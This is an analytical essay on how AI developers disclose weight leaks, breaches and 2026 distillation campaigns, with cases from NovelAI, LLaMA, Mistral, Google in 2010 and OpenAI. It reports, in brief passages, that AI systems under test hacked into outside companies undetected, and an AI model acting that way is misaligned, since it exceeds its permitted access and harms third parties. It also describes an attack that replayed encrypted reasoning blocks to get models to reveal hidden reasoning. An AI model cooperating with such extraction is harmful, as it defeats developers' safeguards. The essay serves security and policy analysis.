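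A company cannot reasonably be expected to announce every successful test. Bug bounties exist to find flaws before criminals do, and a company that had to announce each break-in by a tester would probably invite fewer testers. However, the flaws Cathedral used existed before it arrived, and the possibility that someone else found them first matters more to Anthropic's customers than anything Cathedral did.

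### Who decides what counts as a breach

Anthropic had grounds to describe each of these events as something other than a hostile breach of its own systems. The company had put the March files online itself, the users of Mythos got access through a contractor, and Cathedral had been invited. But a competitor who wanted to know how Claude Code works could learn as much from the packaging error as from a break-in.

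Whether a company calls an event a breach or a packaging error affects what people ask about it. After a breach, customers and reporters want to know who got in, how long they stayed and what else they saw, whereas after a packaging error they want to know whether the company has fixed the package. So a company that calls an event a packaging error may never have to give a full account of it, even if the label is accurate.

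A better rule would require a company to explain publicly what happened whenever outsiders obtained source code or a restricted model, whether through a hacker, a contractor or the company's own mistake. The rule would need a threshold to exclude minor leaks, such as a draft blog post that went online a day early. The company would probably be the first to judge whether an event met the threshold, but it would have to base that judgment on the material that got out, which outsiders can sometimes inspect, as they could with the Claude Code file.

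Cathedral's test shows that the line between a test and a breach can be unclear. Cathedral had permission to test under the bug bounty, but Anthropic says it broke the bounty's rules. If Cathedral merely left some steps out of its report, its access was still authorised, but if it went further than the rules allowed, part of the test was a breach. Anthropic has said only that Cathedral failed to disclose the full extent of its activity, which could describe either case.

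Anthropic does not let other companies decide whether to disclose the flaws it finds in their software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, it will publish serious ones 30 days after telling the maker, down from 90. If attackers are already using a flaw, the period is seven days. Anthropic says it shortened the deadlines because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. That reasoning applies equally to the holes Cathedral found in October.

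A developer could set a similar deadline for publishing accounts of its own breaches, but it could avoid that deadline much more easily. Anthropic can publish a flaw it finds in another company's product without that company's agreement, whereas a developer that finds an intruder in its own network may be the only one who knows there is anything to disclose. A developer can also extend a voluntary deadline. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic had not published some serious flaws that were past its 90-day limit, and gave the maintainers of that software another 30 days.

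Anthropic does volunteer bad news, though often about other people's conduct. In November 2025 it announced that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to hack a small number of targets. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that such disclosures had strengthened the company's reputation for transparency, though some readers complained that the report was vague. A company can choose when to reveal misuse of its product and can present itself as the one that caught the culprits, but it has neither advantage when a reporter asks about files it left unsecured.

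In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year. OpenAI had made a similar admission just over a week before, which may have made the news easier to release, but Anthropic still chose to make its own failure public.

### What a denial about the weights is worth

Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not reach its weights is fairly credible, mainly because Cathedral has not contradicted it, which gives outsiders some independent confirmation. The start-up would have gained enormously by showing that it could get to the weights of a leading model, but the material it reportedly claimed to have included only transcripts, pay data and messages.

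The confirmation is incomplete, though, because Anthropic also says that Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done. If so, Cathedral's report cannot establish the full scope, and Anthropic must be relying on its own records. Stamos reviewed what Cathedral had found, so his review can support a claim about the systems Cathedral reached but provides little evidence about those it did not reach.

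Anthropic's other assurance, that it had no sign of anyone else using the flaws, is weaker because its value depends on how likely the company was to notice. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that somebody had used the flaws before Cathedral. If Anthropic's monitoring would have caught an intruder half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 5 percent. If it would have caught 95 percent of intruders, the chance falls to about half a percent. These figures are illustrative, and outsiders have no good way to estimate the real ones.

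There is some reason to doubt that the monitoring was that good. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's test systems broke into the three outside companies undetected. Those intrusions went from Anthropic's systems into other companies', so they may have involved different monitoring. Still, a company can have no evidence of an intrusion because it has not looked in the right place.

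It also matters why an intruder did not reach the weights. A security control may have stopped Cathedral, or Cathedral may have stopped voluntarily, as a tester trying to minimize access should. "Not reached" is true in either case, but only a security control would stop the next intruder. Infobae describes a similar test of OpenAI in July 2026, in which three researchers from Hacktron AI got from the company's public developer forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours, spending under $3,000 on AI. They did not reach a model either, but they got a good part of the way from a public website to the company's most valuable systems.

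An outside investigator could check much of this with the access records for the systems that store the weights, the records of data leaving the network, and a list of the accounts an intruder could have taken over. A transfer as large as a leading model's weights ought to show up in the network records. The company would probably be paying the investigator, which is a conflict of interest, and an intruder may have altered the records. Even so, a published finding that listed the records the investigator had seen would be much stronger evidence than a spokesperson's statement.

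No such check would cover the Slack messages, in which staff may well have described how they trained an advanced model. Even if Anthropic is right that its weights were safe in October, it could still have exposed algorithmic secrets.

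## Model weights that did get out: NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral

The model weights of at least three AI developers have spread online without permission. Hackers took the weights of the anime image generator NovelAI in October 2022. People with legitimate access leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023 and of a language model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. All three models were weak by 2026 standards, so the harm they caused is a poor guide to what a theft would do now. The cases are more useful as evidence of how fast copies spread and what a developer can achieve by making a statement afterwards.

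### NovelAI, October 2022

A small US company, Anlatan, ran NovelAI as a subscription service for writing stories with AI. On 3 October 2022 it added an image generator, made by training the publicly available model Stable Diffusion on anime pictures. Three days later, hackers broke in and released the model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). Anyone could download the files through a file-sharing link and make pictures for free, while Anlatan charged $10 to $25 a month.

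Anlatan announced the breach on Twitter within a day. It said intruders had got into its repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and that source code had leaked. The statement may have been useful to subscribers, who could ask whether the hackers had also seen their stories or payment details, but it did nothing to stop the copying.

On 30 November, almost eight weeks after the breach, GitHub (2022) published a notice in which Anlatan asked it to take down a repository and 23 copies made by other users. Anlatan wrote that it had caught the repository's owner distributing its model and code once before. The repository contained some of Anlatan's code and links to the leaked files, so taking it down would have removed the links but not the files themselves.

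The leak reached people in China, whom Anlatan had barely been serving. According to Zhang and colleagues, China had no image generators of its own before October 2022, and people there had trouble using foreign ones. The leaked model then spread quickly on Chinese social media, along with tutorials. They collected 197,068 orders from a leading Chinese platform where customers commission artists, and compared anime character paintings with wallpaper, which the leaked model couldn't produce. They report that after the leak the average price of the anime paintings fell by 64 percent relative to wallpaper, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent.

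Those numbers make sense if they are changes in logarithms, which economists often use, but not if they are ordinary percentages, because 121 percent more orders at a 64 percent lower price would bring in less money. Read as logarithms, they mean that the price fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak still won 97 percent of the orders after it, so newcomers did not take over the market.

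NovelAI later published the weights of what it called its oldest anime model, *nai-anime-v1-full*, for research and personal use. The first upload is dated 20 August, apparently in 2024. The image service was three days old when it was hacked, so this was probably the stolen model or a closely related one. NovelAI's description of the model did not mention the leak. The stolen files had by then been available for nearly two years, so publishing the weights mainly gave people a lawful way to use them.

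### LLaMA, March 2023

LLaMA's weights got out without anyone breaking into Meta. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to applicants it approved, for non-commercial research. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. People who download a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central copy to remove. Somebody else then proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, with the stated aim of saving the company bandwidth. About a week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

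Meta told reporters within days that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and that it still thought its way of releasing the model struck the right balance. It did not say who had leaked the weights or how many people it had approved. It kept sending the weights to researchers, and later in March asked GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked copy.

Neither the statement nor the takedown request visibly slowed the spread of the model. In June, the leak prompted US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to write to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks before it released LLaMA. Explaining how the approval process had failed would have helped Meta answer them, and could have helped other developers considering a similar release. In July, Meta let almost anyone, including most businesses, download the successor,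 Llama 2, so it no longer had an approval process of that kind to defend.

### Mistral, January 2024

On 28 January 2024 an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A link appeared on 4chan. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good and noticed that it used the same instruction format as Mistral's models. Some concluded that it had come from Mistral, while others thought somebody had trained a public model to imitate one of Mistral's.

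On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2. The copy was quantised, meaning that its numbers were stored less precisely to make the file smaller. It was also watermarked, which may be how Mistral knew where the leak had started, since a watermark can identify the recipient of a copy. Mensch suggested on Hugging Face that the uploader credit Mistral, but he did not demand that they take the files down.

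Unlike the statements from Anlatan and Meta, Mistral's told people things they could not have confidently learned from the files: the model was genuine, it was old, and Mistral had built it on another developer's model. Confirmation that it was genuine probably made the files more attractive, and the other two facts may have made them less so. The statement also revealed that some of Mistral's customers held copies of its weights.

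A few months earlier, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) had advised developers to be careful about partners with access to weights. Their paper, *Deployment corrections*, covers how a company can respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The company can block particular users, limit how many answers the model gives in an hour, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. All of these depend on the company controlling access to the model, so none of them works on a leaked copy.

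### Whether there has been a confirmed theft

On an ordinary reading, the NovelAI breach was a confirmed, publicly documented weight theft. Outsiders broke in, took a model and published it. Anlatan announced the breach and swore in a notice to GitHub, under penalty of perjury, that it owned the leaked material, which it described as "our model and development code". Yet Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, more than three years after the breach.

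The most likely explanation is that Bengio and colleagues were not counting models like NovelAI's. Their report covers general-purpose AI, models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and concentrates on the risks from the most capable ones, whereas NovelAI's generator made anime images. LLaMA and Mistral's model were general-purpose, but their weights got out through people with authorized access, which many people would call a leak and not a theft. It is also possible that Bengio and colleagues overlooked NovelAI.

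If weight theft means any unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control, the NovelAI case clearly qualifies. The LLaMA and Mistral cases are harder to classify, because Meta and Mistral had already shared copies outside their own systems and relied on the recipients to keep to the terms.

In an earlier leak, Stable Diffusion reportedly appeared on 4chan in August 2022, before its official release, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Its developers were about to publish the weights anyway, so the leak mostly took away their control over the timing.

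Some model weights have got out, which people may not realize when they hear that there has been no confirmed theft. But these leaks do not show that hackers routinely steal language models. A more serious limitation is that the public learned of every leak because somebody posted the files. A thief who kept a copy private would leave no such evidence, so the list of known cases would look the same whether there had been several quiet thefts or none. As far as anyone outside the company knows, the intrusions at Anthropic in 2026 did not add a case to the list.

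### Announcing a theft when the files are already public

Through proliferation signalling, an announcement can reveal that a copy exists and that such a theft can succeed. It could also confirm to the thief or a potential buyer that the copy is genuine, and hint at how the thief obtained it.

When the weights are already on a public file-sharing network, anyone can find them, and their presence shows that weights can get out, even before the developer says anything. An official statement will still alert some people who never look at 4chan. But reporters covered the LLaMA torrent without Meta announcing it, and people interested enough to run a large language model in early 2023 were likely to hear about it anyway.

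A takedown request can do more than an announcement to help people find leaked files. GitHub publishes the requests it receives, and Anlatan's lists the addresses of all 24 repositories. Even after GitHub removed the contents, a reader could have used those addresses to identify accounts whose owners might still have the files or know where to find them.

Confirming that the files are genuine can still matter. People disagreed for three days about where miqu-1-70b had come from, until Mensch told them. Anyone reluctant to download an unknown file could then be more confident about what it was. The effect was small because people could already test the model, and its usefulness did not depend on who had made it.

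A public copy of the weights may leave only the route of the leak secret. Mensch's remark about the customer showed that someone who wanted Mistral's weights could try hacking or bribing somebody at a company that used its models, instead of attacking Mistral itself. That information was worth protecting even though the leaked files could not be recalled. So a developer whose weights are on a public network has almost no security reason to deny the leak, but it may have a good reason to be vague about how it happened.

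### Announcing a theft when one thief has the files

Keeping a theft secret is more useful if a single thief has taken the weights and not shared them. Before an announcement, perhaps only the thief and the developer know that the copy exists. Afterwards, criminals, companies and governments without a comparable model know too, and they may try to buy the copy or steal it. Stealing it could be much easier than stealing from the developer, because a thief is unlikely to guard a hard drive as well as a large AI company guards its servers. If the developer names its suspect, it also tells them where to start looking.

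An announcement makes the most difference with thieves who have not thought about selling the model. A departing employee might have kept a copy out of resentment, or a hacker might have grabbed every large file on a server without knowing what was in them, and either could learn from the news that the files were worth a lot of money. A thief who always meant to sell will look for buyers anyway, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted the model for itself probably won't sell at any price. The chance that the thief had not thought about selling should therefore count for a lot in the developer's decision, and the intruder's behavior may provide some evidence about it.

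The news that a theft is possible probably matters less. The most capable states would learn little from it, since RAND had already said publicly that nobody could yet reach SL5. If the victim had claimed very strong protection, such as SL4, other attackers would learn that it could be beaten. But other developers with similar protection would learn this too, and they probably need the news more, because attackers already have a reason to try, while a board that believes its weights are safe has little reason to spend more on guarding them.

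An announcement helps a buyer more than the thief to confirm that the copy is genuine. If the developer sells access to the model, the thief can put the same questions to the copy and to the official service and compare the answers. A buyer can't rely on a seller's demonstration, because a fraudulent seller could secretly forward the buyer's questions to the official service. A careful buyer could ask the seller to change the model in a way the official service does not allow, but many buyers would still be unsure, and would pay less or walk away. If the developer announced which model it had lost, and when, it would remove much of that doubt without the seller having to do anything.

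The developer can limit this by leaving out the model's name and the date. But outsiders need to know roughly how capable the stolen model is to judge how worried to be, and a company that says only that it has lost "a model" will face questions it has to refuse to answer.

Silence also works only as long as the thief stays quiet. A private copy can become a public torrent at any time, and after that, secrecy protects nothing except perhaps the details of how the weights were taken. A developer that stays silent for this reason should at least keep searching for public copies and have a statement ready in case one appears.

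These arguments apply much more to public disclosure than to narrower kinds. Buyers learn nothing from a confidential report to a government unless it leaks, and a warning to other developers can describe a method of attack without mentioning that anyone lost weights. So a developer with good reason to fear proliferation signalling still has to explain why it told nobody at all.

In all the known leaks, the files were public before the developer spoke, so these cases don't show how great the danger is that an announcement will lead a second party to a copy that one thief is hiding. No documented case exists of this happening, but that is weak reassurance because there is also no documented case of a developer announcing such a theft.

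### Separating the fact from the method

Computer security specialists have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI developers have. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces the argument back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and the owner can change a key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the idea more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used".

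The modern version of Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrecy. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* grants that hiding how a well-built system works may slow attackers down. The objection is to making secrecy the main defence, because it gives the owner a false sense of safety and the flaws exist whether or not anyone has described them. The usual compromise is to tell a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public, which security specialists call coordinated disclosure.

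This is good guidance on disclosing the method of a theft. If a second thief could use the same route, the developer should close it before giving details. Afterwards the details are much less useful to attackers and may still help other companies find the same hole. Some routes take a long time to close. Mistral could not use a software patch to stop its customers' employees from leaking the weights, although it could give the weights to fewer customers. Publishing a method also helps only attackers if nobody acts on it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites on open-source software, has noted that opening up code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

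Kerckhoffs's principle is less helpful on whether to disclose a theft. Weights are closer to a cipher's key than to its design, since they have to stay secret. But a developer cannot replace stolen weights the way an army replaces a stolen key, because training a new model does not disable the old one. A developer that hides a theft to keep the thief from finding buyers is not relying on obscurity in the sense that Kerckhoffs warned about, though one that hides it to conceal its poor security comes much closer to doing so.

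A developer can disclose that its model got out without saying how. Anlatan could have announced its breach without mentioning GitHub, and Mensch could have confirmed that the model was Mistral's without mentioning a customer. A developer that fears helping the next thief can therefore leave the method out of its statement. Only the fear of drawing attention to the stolen copy is a reason to make no statement at all.

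## Warning other companies: Google in 2010 and the AI labs in 2026

A developer can often leave the method of an attack out of a public statement without harming the public, but the method is the detail other companies need most. In January 2010, after hackers had attacked Google and at least twenty other companies, Google made a public statement and sent private warnings. In 2026, American AI developers were exchanging warnings about Chinese competitors who copied their models, and they publicly accused some of those competitors.

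### Google's announcement of January 2010

On 12 January 2010 Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote in a blog post, *A new approach to China* (2010), that Google had detected a sophisticated attack from China on its corporate systems in mid-December. He said the attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and that Google had found they had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Mark (2010) reported in *Google May Pull Plug on China* that Google was informing those companies.

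Google disclosed the attack about four weeks after noticing it, while OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the news for more than a year. But Google did not name the other companies targeted, so each could decide whether to disclose the attack. Adobe said the same day that attackers had hit its network too, but few of the others came forward. Google had good reasons not to name them. It may not have known whether the attackers had broken into each company or only tried to, and a company that learns of its own breach from the news can't tell its customers first.

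Google could call the twenty companies directly, so its blog post was more useful to companies it had not identified as targets, which now had a reason to search their own networks. However, it didn't include any details of what to look for. Two days after the post, Microsoft said that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in its Internet Explorer browser, and on 21 January it issued an emergency patch that benefited everyone who used the browser. Microsoft probably hurried because of the publicity, but any of the victims could have told it about the flaw in private.

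Google's investigation also found separate intrusions in which third parties routinely read the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists connected with China. Google (2010) explained in a March follow-up that the intruders had most likely tricked the activists with fake messages or put malicious software on their computers. An activist who read about this could change a password and clean an infected computer. Google could write to the activists it had identified, but only a public statement would reach the others.

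In 2013 the Washington Post reported that the intruders had also reached records of US surveillance orders, which are secret demands for data on people the government is watching. Such records could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the Americans had found. Google's announcement in January 2010 did not mention them, perhaps because Google did not yet know how far the intruders had got, or because the law barred it from discussing the orders. The omission is easy to defend, since the government needed this information urgently but the public and the other targeted companies could not have acted on it. Still, people who praised Google's openness in 2010 had not heard about what may have been the most damaging part of the breach.

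### The distillation accusations of 2026

In 2026, the AI developers accused Chinese companies of distillation. The companies had collected the models' answers through accounts, many of them fraudulent, without breaking into the developers' systems. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so the accounts also got around its regional restrictions.

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it wrote that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

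In late June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter to US lawmakers. Risky Business' *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic alleged in the letter 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, added their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

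OpenAI published its own account on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It had seen a low volume of suspicious activity from 1 July, followed on 24 and 25 July by 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and said it had fully disrupted it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved was working together.

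OpenAI did not report a break-in or any stolen weights. It said the operators had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning, the notes it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI normally keeps these notes from users because they make good training data for a competitor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes the method. OpenAI encrypts the notes and sends them as a block of unreadable text to the user's software, which returns the block with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. They did not need the key because they were trying to get OpenAI's own system to decrypt the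 text. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

### The evidence and the replies

The accusers published very different amounts of evidence. Anthropic traced Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, according to Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited*. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. When he asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons". Those reasons may be real, since explaining how it recognised Moonshot's people would help them hide next time, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the attribution.

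The agencies gave long lists of the models that each company had copied, but some of the details are inconsistent. They said that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, though it may have used it for a later version. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. None of this shows that the main accusation is wrong, but the three agencies should have checked their advisory more carefully.

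There is also a dispute about how Moonshot developed Kimi K3, a strong model it released in July for anyone to download. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The three agencies repeated this in September. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from an older Claude model, not Fable 5, Colville writes. Moonshot could have cleaned its data well enough to hide the traces, or the government may have unpublished intelligence. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers complained that the government had offered no evidence.

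Moonshot denied the July accusations, according to a CNN report carried by Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*. According to Tom's Hardware, the company denied creating K3 by distillation. That denial does not address OpenAI's later claim, because people at Moonshot could have tried to extract OpenAI's reasoning in July without getting anything they could use in a model that was already out. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

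A public accusation tends to start this sort of argument about who did it, which can go on for months. Other developers can mostly ignore that argument when protecting themselves.

### What another developer needs to know

The fraudulent accounts are hard to spot individually. If the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had shared the work equally over the 45 days, each would have sent about 26 requests a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. OpenAI's 16,000 suspicious requests averaged about four per user. The operators also spread their requests over several developers, cloud companies and resellers, and their software automatically switches to another route when somebody blocks one. So each company sees only part of a campaign, and a developer that blocks the operators may send them to a competitor.

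A useful warning therefore describes a pattern that the recipient can search for in its own records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several from the agencies' advisory:

- accounts that run day and night without the pauses a person would take
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once
- groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way
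- sudden changes in the metadata that identifies a user

A developer can do more with specifics, such as the wording of the suspicious requests, the addresses they came from and the resellers that passed them on. In its warning about hidden reasoning, OpenAI also noted that any system may have the same weakness if users can carry its encrypted notes from one conversation to another. An engineer at another company could test for that in an afternoon, without knowing which model the operators were after, how many notes they had obtained or whether they worked for Moonshot.

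For a real break-in, the equivalent would be the flaw the intruder used, the files it left behind and the servers it sent the data to. The recipient would still not need to know whether the intruder had taken any weights, though knowing might affect how much money and time it spends on checking. A security team that hears about "an intrusion through this login tool" may leave the check until next week, but it will probably work through the weekend if it hears that weights were stolen.

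### How the warnings travel

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warn one another about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that they use the forum to detect distillation campaigns and work out who is responsible, much as security companies have long shared information about hackers. If one member recognises a group of accounts from another's description, the two can combine what they know about a campaign that each had seen only in part.

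The Frontier Model Forum also publishes general guidance. *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) describes common methods of unauthorised copying and aims to help developers agree on norms. Developers have to agree on what they are warning about because distillation is also a normal technique that they use to make smaller versions of their own models.

Governments provide a second route for warnings. OpenAI shared its September findings with government information-sharing channels as well as the Forum. An agency can compare a developer's report with classified intelligence and other companies' reports, then publish a warning that doesn't reveal which company supplied which detail. It can also reach companies outside the Forum, including the cloud platforms and resellers that carry much of the traffic. The three agencies asked for more sharing with these companies, according to MeriTalk's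 *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 had already called for an information sharing and analysis centre, a standing body like those that banks and other industries use to exchange warnings.

### What keeps rivals from sharing

Sharing remained limited in April 2026 because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed them to tell one another, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Hindustan Times carried. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from coordinating, and a good warning includes some information that rivals ought not to discuss, such as who a company's customers are and how much they use. If three companies that dominate a market agree to refuse the same customer, a court might consider it a boycott. The risk is highest for warnings about distillation, because the companies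 are joining forces against a competitor that sells a cheaper product. Sharing technical details of a break-in is much less likely to cause legal trouble, since telling a rival about a flaw in a login tool doesn't fix prices or divide up customers.

A company also has trade secrets to protect. If it explains how someone extracted its model's hidden reasoning, it may have to reveal how it hides that reasoning, which a competitor's engineers could learn from. A report of a break-in can reveal even more, because the intruder's path through the network shows how the network is built and where the company keeps its most valuable research. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing only the details a recipient would search for and leaving out how they found them.

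Embarrassment may be the hardest obstacle to remove. The companies that receive a warning compete with the victim for customers and staff, and any of them could mention the breach to a customer choosing between suppliers. A developer that reports an intruder in its network also has to admit that its defences failed, whereas one that reports distillation can present itself as the victim of people who lied to get accounts. The labs' cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would warn one another about break-ins.

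AI labs have a selfish reason to share warnings, at least against a common opponent. If Moonshot cannot copy Claude, it can copy GPT and still build a strong competitor to Anthropic's products, so Anthropic benefits from OpenAI's defences. The incentives are less clear after a theft of weights, because a rival's loss may also be a chance to win its customers. But a company that withholds a warning can hardly expect to receive one when the same intruder gets into its own network.

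### Warning peers without telling the public

The companies have shown that they can exchange warnings in private, and independent researchers provided an even clearer example of a private warning in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that in early July the researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that they could take a strong model's encrypted notes and get a weaker model from the same company to write them out. They told the companies before publishing, and the attacks no longer worked after the companies had acknowledged the report. Their paper is dated 10 August, so the public learned about the flaw when it was much less useful to attackers.

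OpenAI published its account of the July campaign seven weeks after the date on that paper. For the other members of the Forum, the date of any private warning matters more than the date of publication. If OpenAI told them in July, they could have looked for the same operators while the campaign was still running or soon after. If it waited until September, the warning was much less useful, because the researchers had already publicly described a similar attack.

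A warning is easier to keep private when few companies receive it. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 5 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With five recipients, the chance of a leak is about 23 percent. With twenty, the number of companies Google mentioned in 2010, it is about 64 percent. A developer that warns twenty companies should therefore have a public statement ready and word the warning so that a leak does little harm, usually by not mentioning the weight theft.

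Attackers can read public warnings too, a drawback that private warnings mostly avoid. The three agencies advised developers to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers. Help Net Security reports that they also suggested moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them. These tricks work best on people who do not expect them, yet the agencies marked the advisory for unrestricted sharing. They did write, however, that the Chinese companies already test the answers they get for signs of such countermeasures. OpenAI's post had a similar drawback. It said that the company's next step was to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products, which suggested that the partner-hosted models were still less protected.

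But a private warning reaches only the companies the sender thinks to warn. A small developer outside the Forum may have the same flaw, and so may a company that nobody knows the attackers have targeted. Private warnings also leave out customers. One flaw that OpenAI fixed would have let someone who obtained another user's encrypted notes recover their contents, and a customer who had stored such notes carelessly would want to know. Customers would also want to know that a developer may secretly give worse answers to accounts it suspects, since some of those customers will be innocent.

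A private warning does not replace a public statement, but a developer can warn its peers first and tell the public once it has fixed the flaw and the peers have had time to check their own systems.

### The charge of selective disclosure

Developers readily accuse Chinese rivals in public, but outsiders have often had to reveal the developers' own failures. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach quiet, and journalists or outside researchers revealed Anthropic's leaks and intrusions in 2026. A suspicious reader could conclude that the companies disclose incidents when doing so helps them in Washington and keep quiet about embarrassing ones.

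OpenAI and Anthropic have a policy motive for accusing Chinese developers of distillation. Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to lawmakers and, according to Risky Business, argued there that distillation would help China's army and turn American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. Both companies sell access to models they don't release, while most Chinese developers let anyone download theirs, which makes the Chinese models cheaper to use. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) describes the debate, after Kimi K3 came out, over whether unauthorised distillation gave the US government grounds to restrict such open models. A restriction would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from some of their cheapest competition.

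Some evidence points the other way. In the same week that Kratsios accused Moonshot, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called K3 "pretty good" and said he could not yet judge whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. If OpenAI had only wanted a useful accusation, it could have joined in. Both developers also disclosed that summer that their own AI systems had broken into other companies, which did not help them in Washington.

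The companies can also reply that naming a foreign rival protects others, and to some extent it does. A cloud company that knows Moonshot is behind a campaign can look more closely at customers with links to it, and a reseller can no longer claim it did not know whom it was serving. But describing the method provides most of the protection. A developer could block the accounts and fix the replay flaw just as well if OpenAI had written "a competitor" instead of "Moonshot". The name is more useful to governments, which can impose sanctions or complain to Beijing, and it is the detail that does the most harm if it is wrong.

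A disclosure that serves the company's interests can still be useful. Google used its 2010 announcement to explain why it would stop censoring its search results in China, and the timing helped it look like the victim. Google's self-interest did not leave the activists whose email someone was reading any worse off. A developer's self-interest is a reason to check its claims, and it also helps to ask how much of the disclosure defenders could use.

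By that measure, OpenAI's posts do fairly well. The company described the method in September and published a follow-up in November, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, with lessons for other developers. It reported that in its own automated tests, attackers had recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0 percent of attempts on average, against 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. The first figure is unflattering for OpenAI's flagship model, although the company published it only when it also had the second. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, which discussed subsidies and the Chinese army, was less useful to a security engineer.

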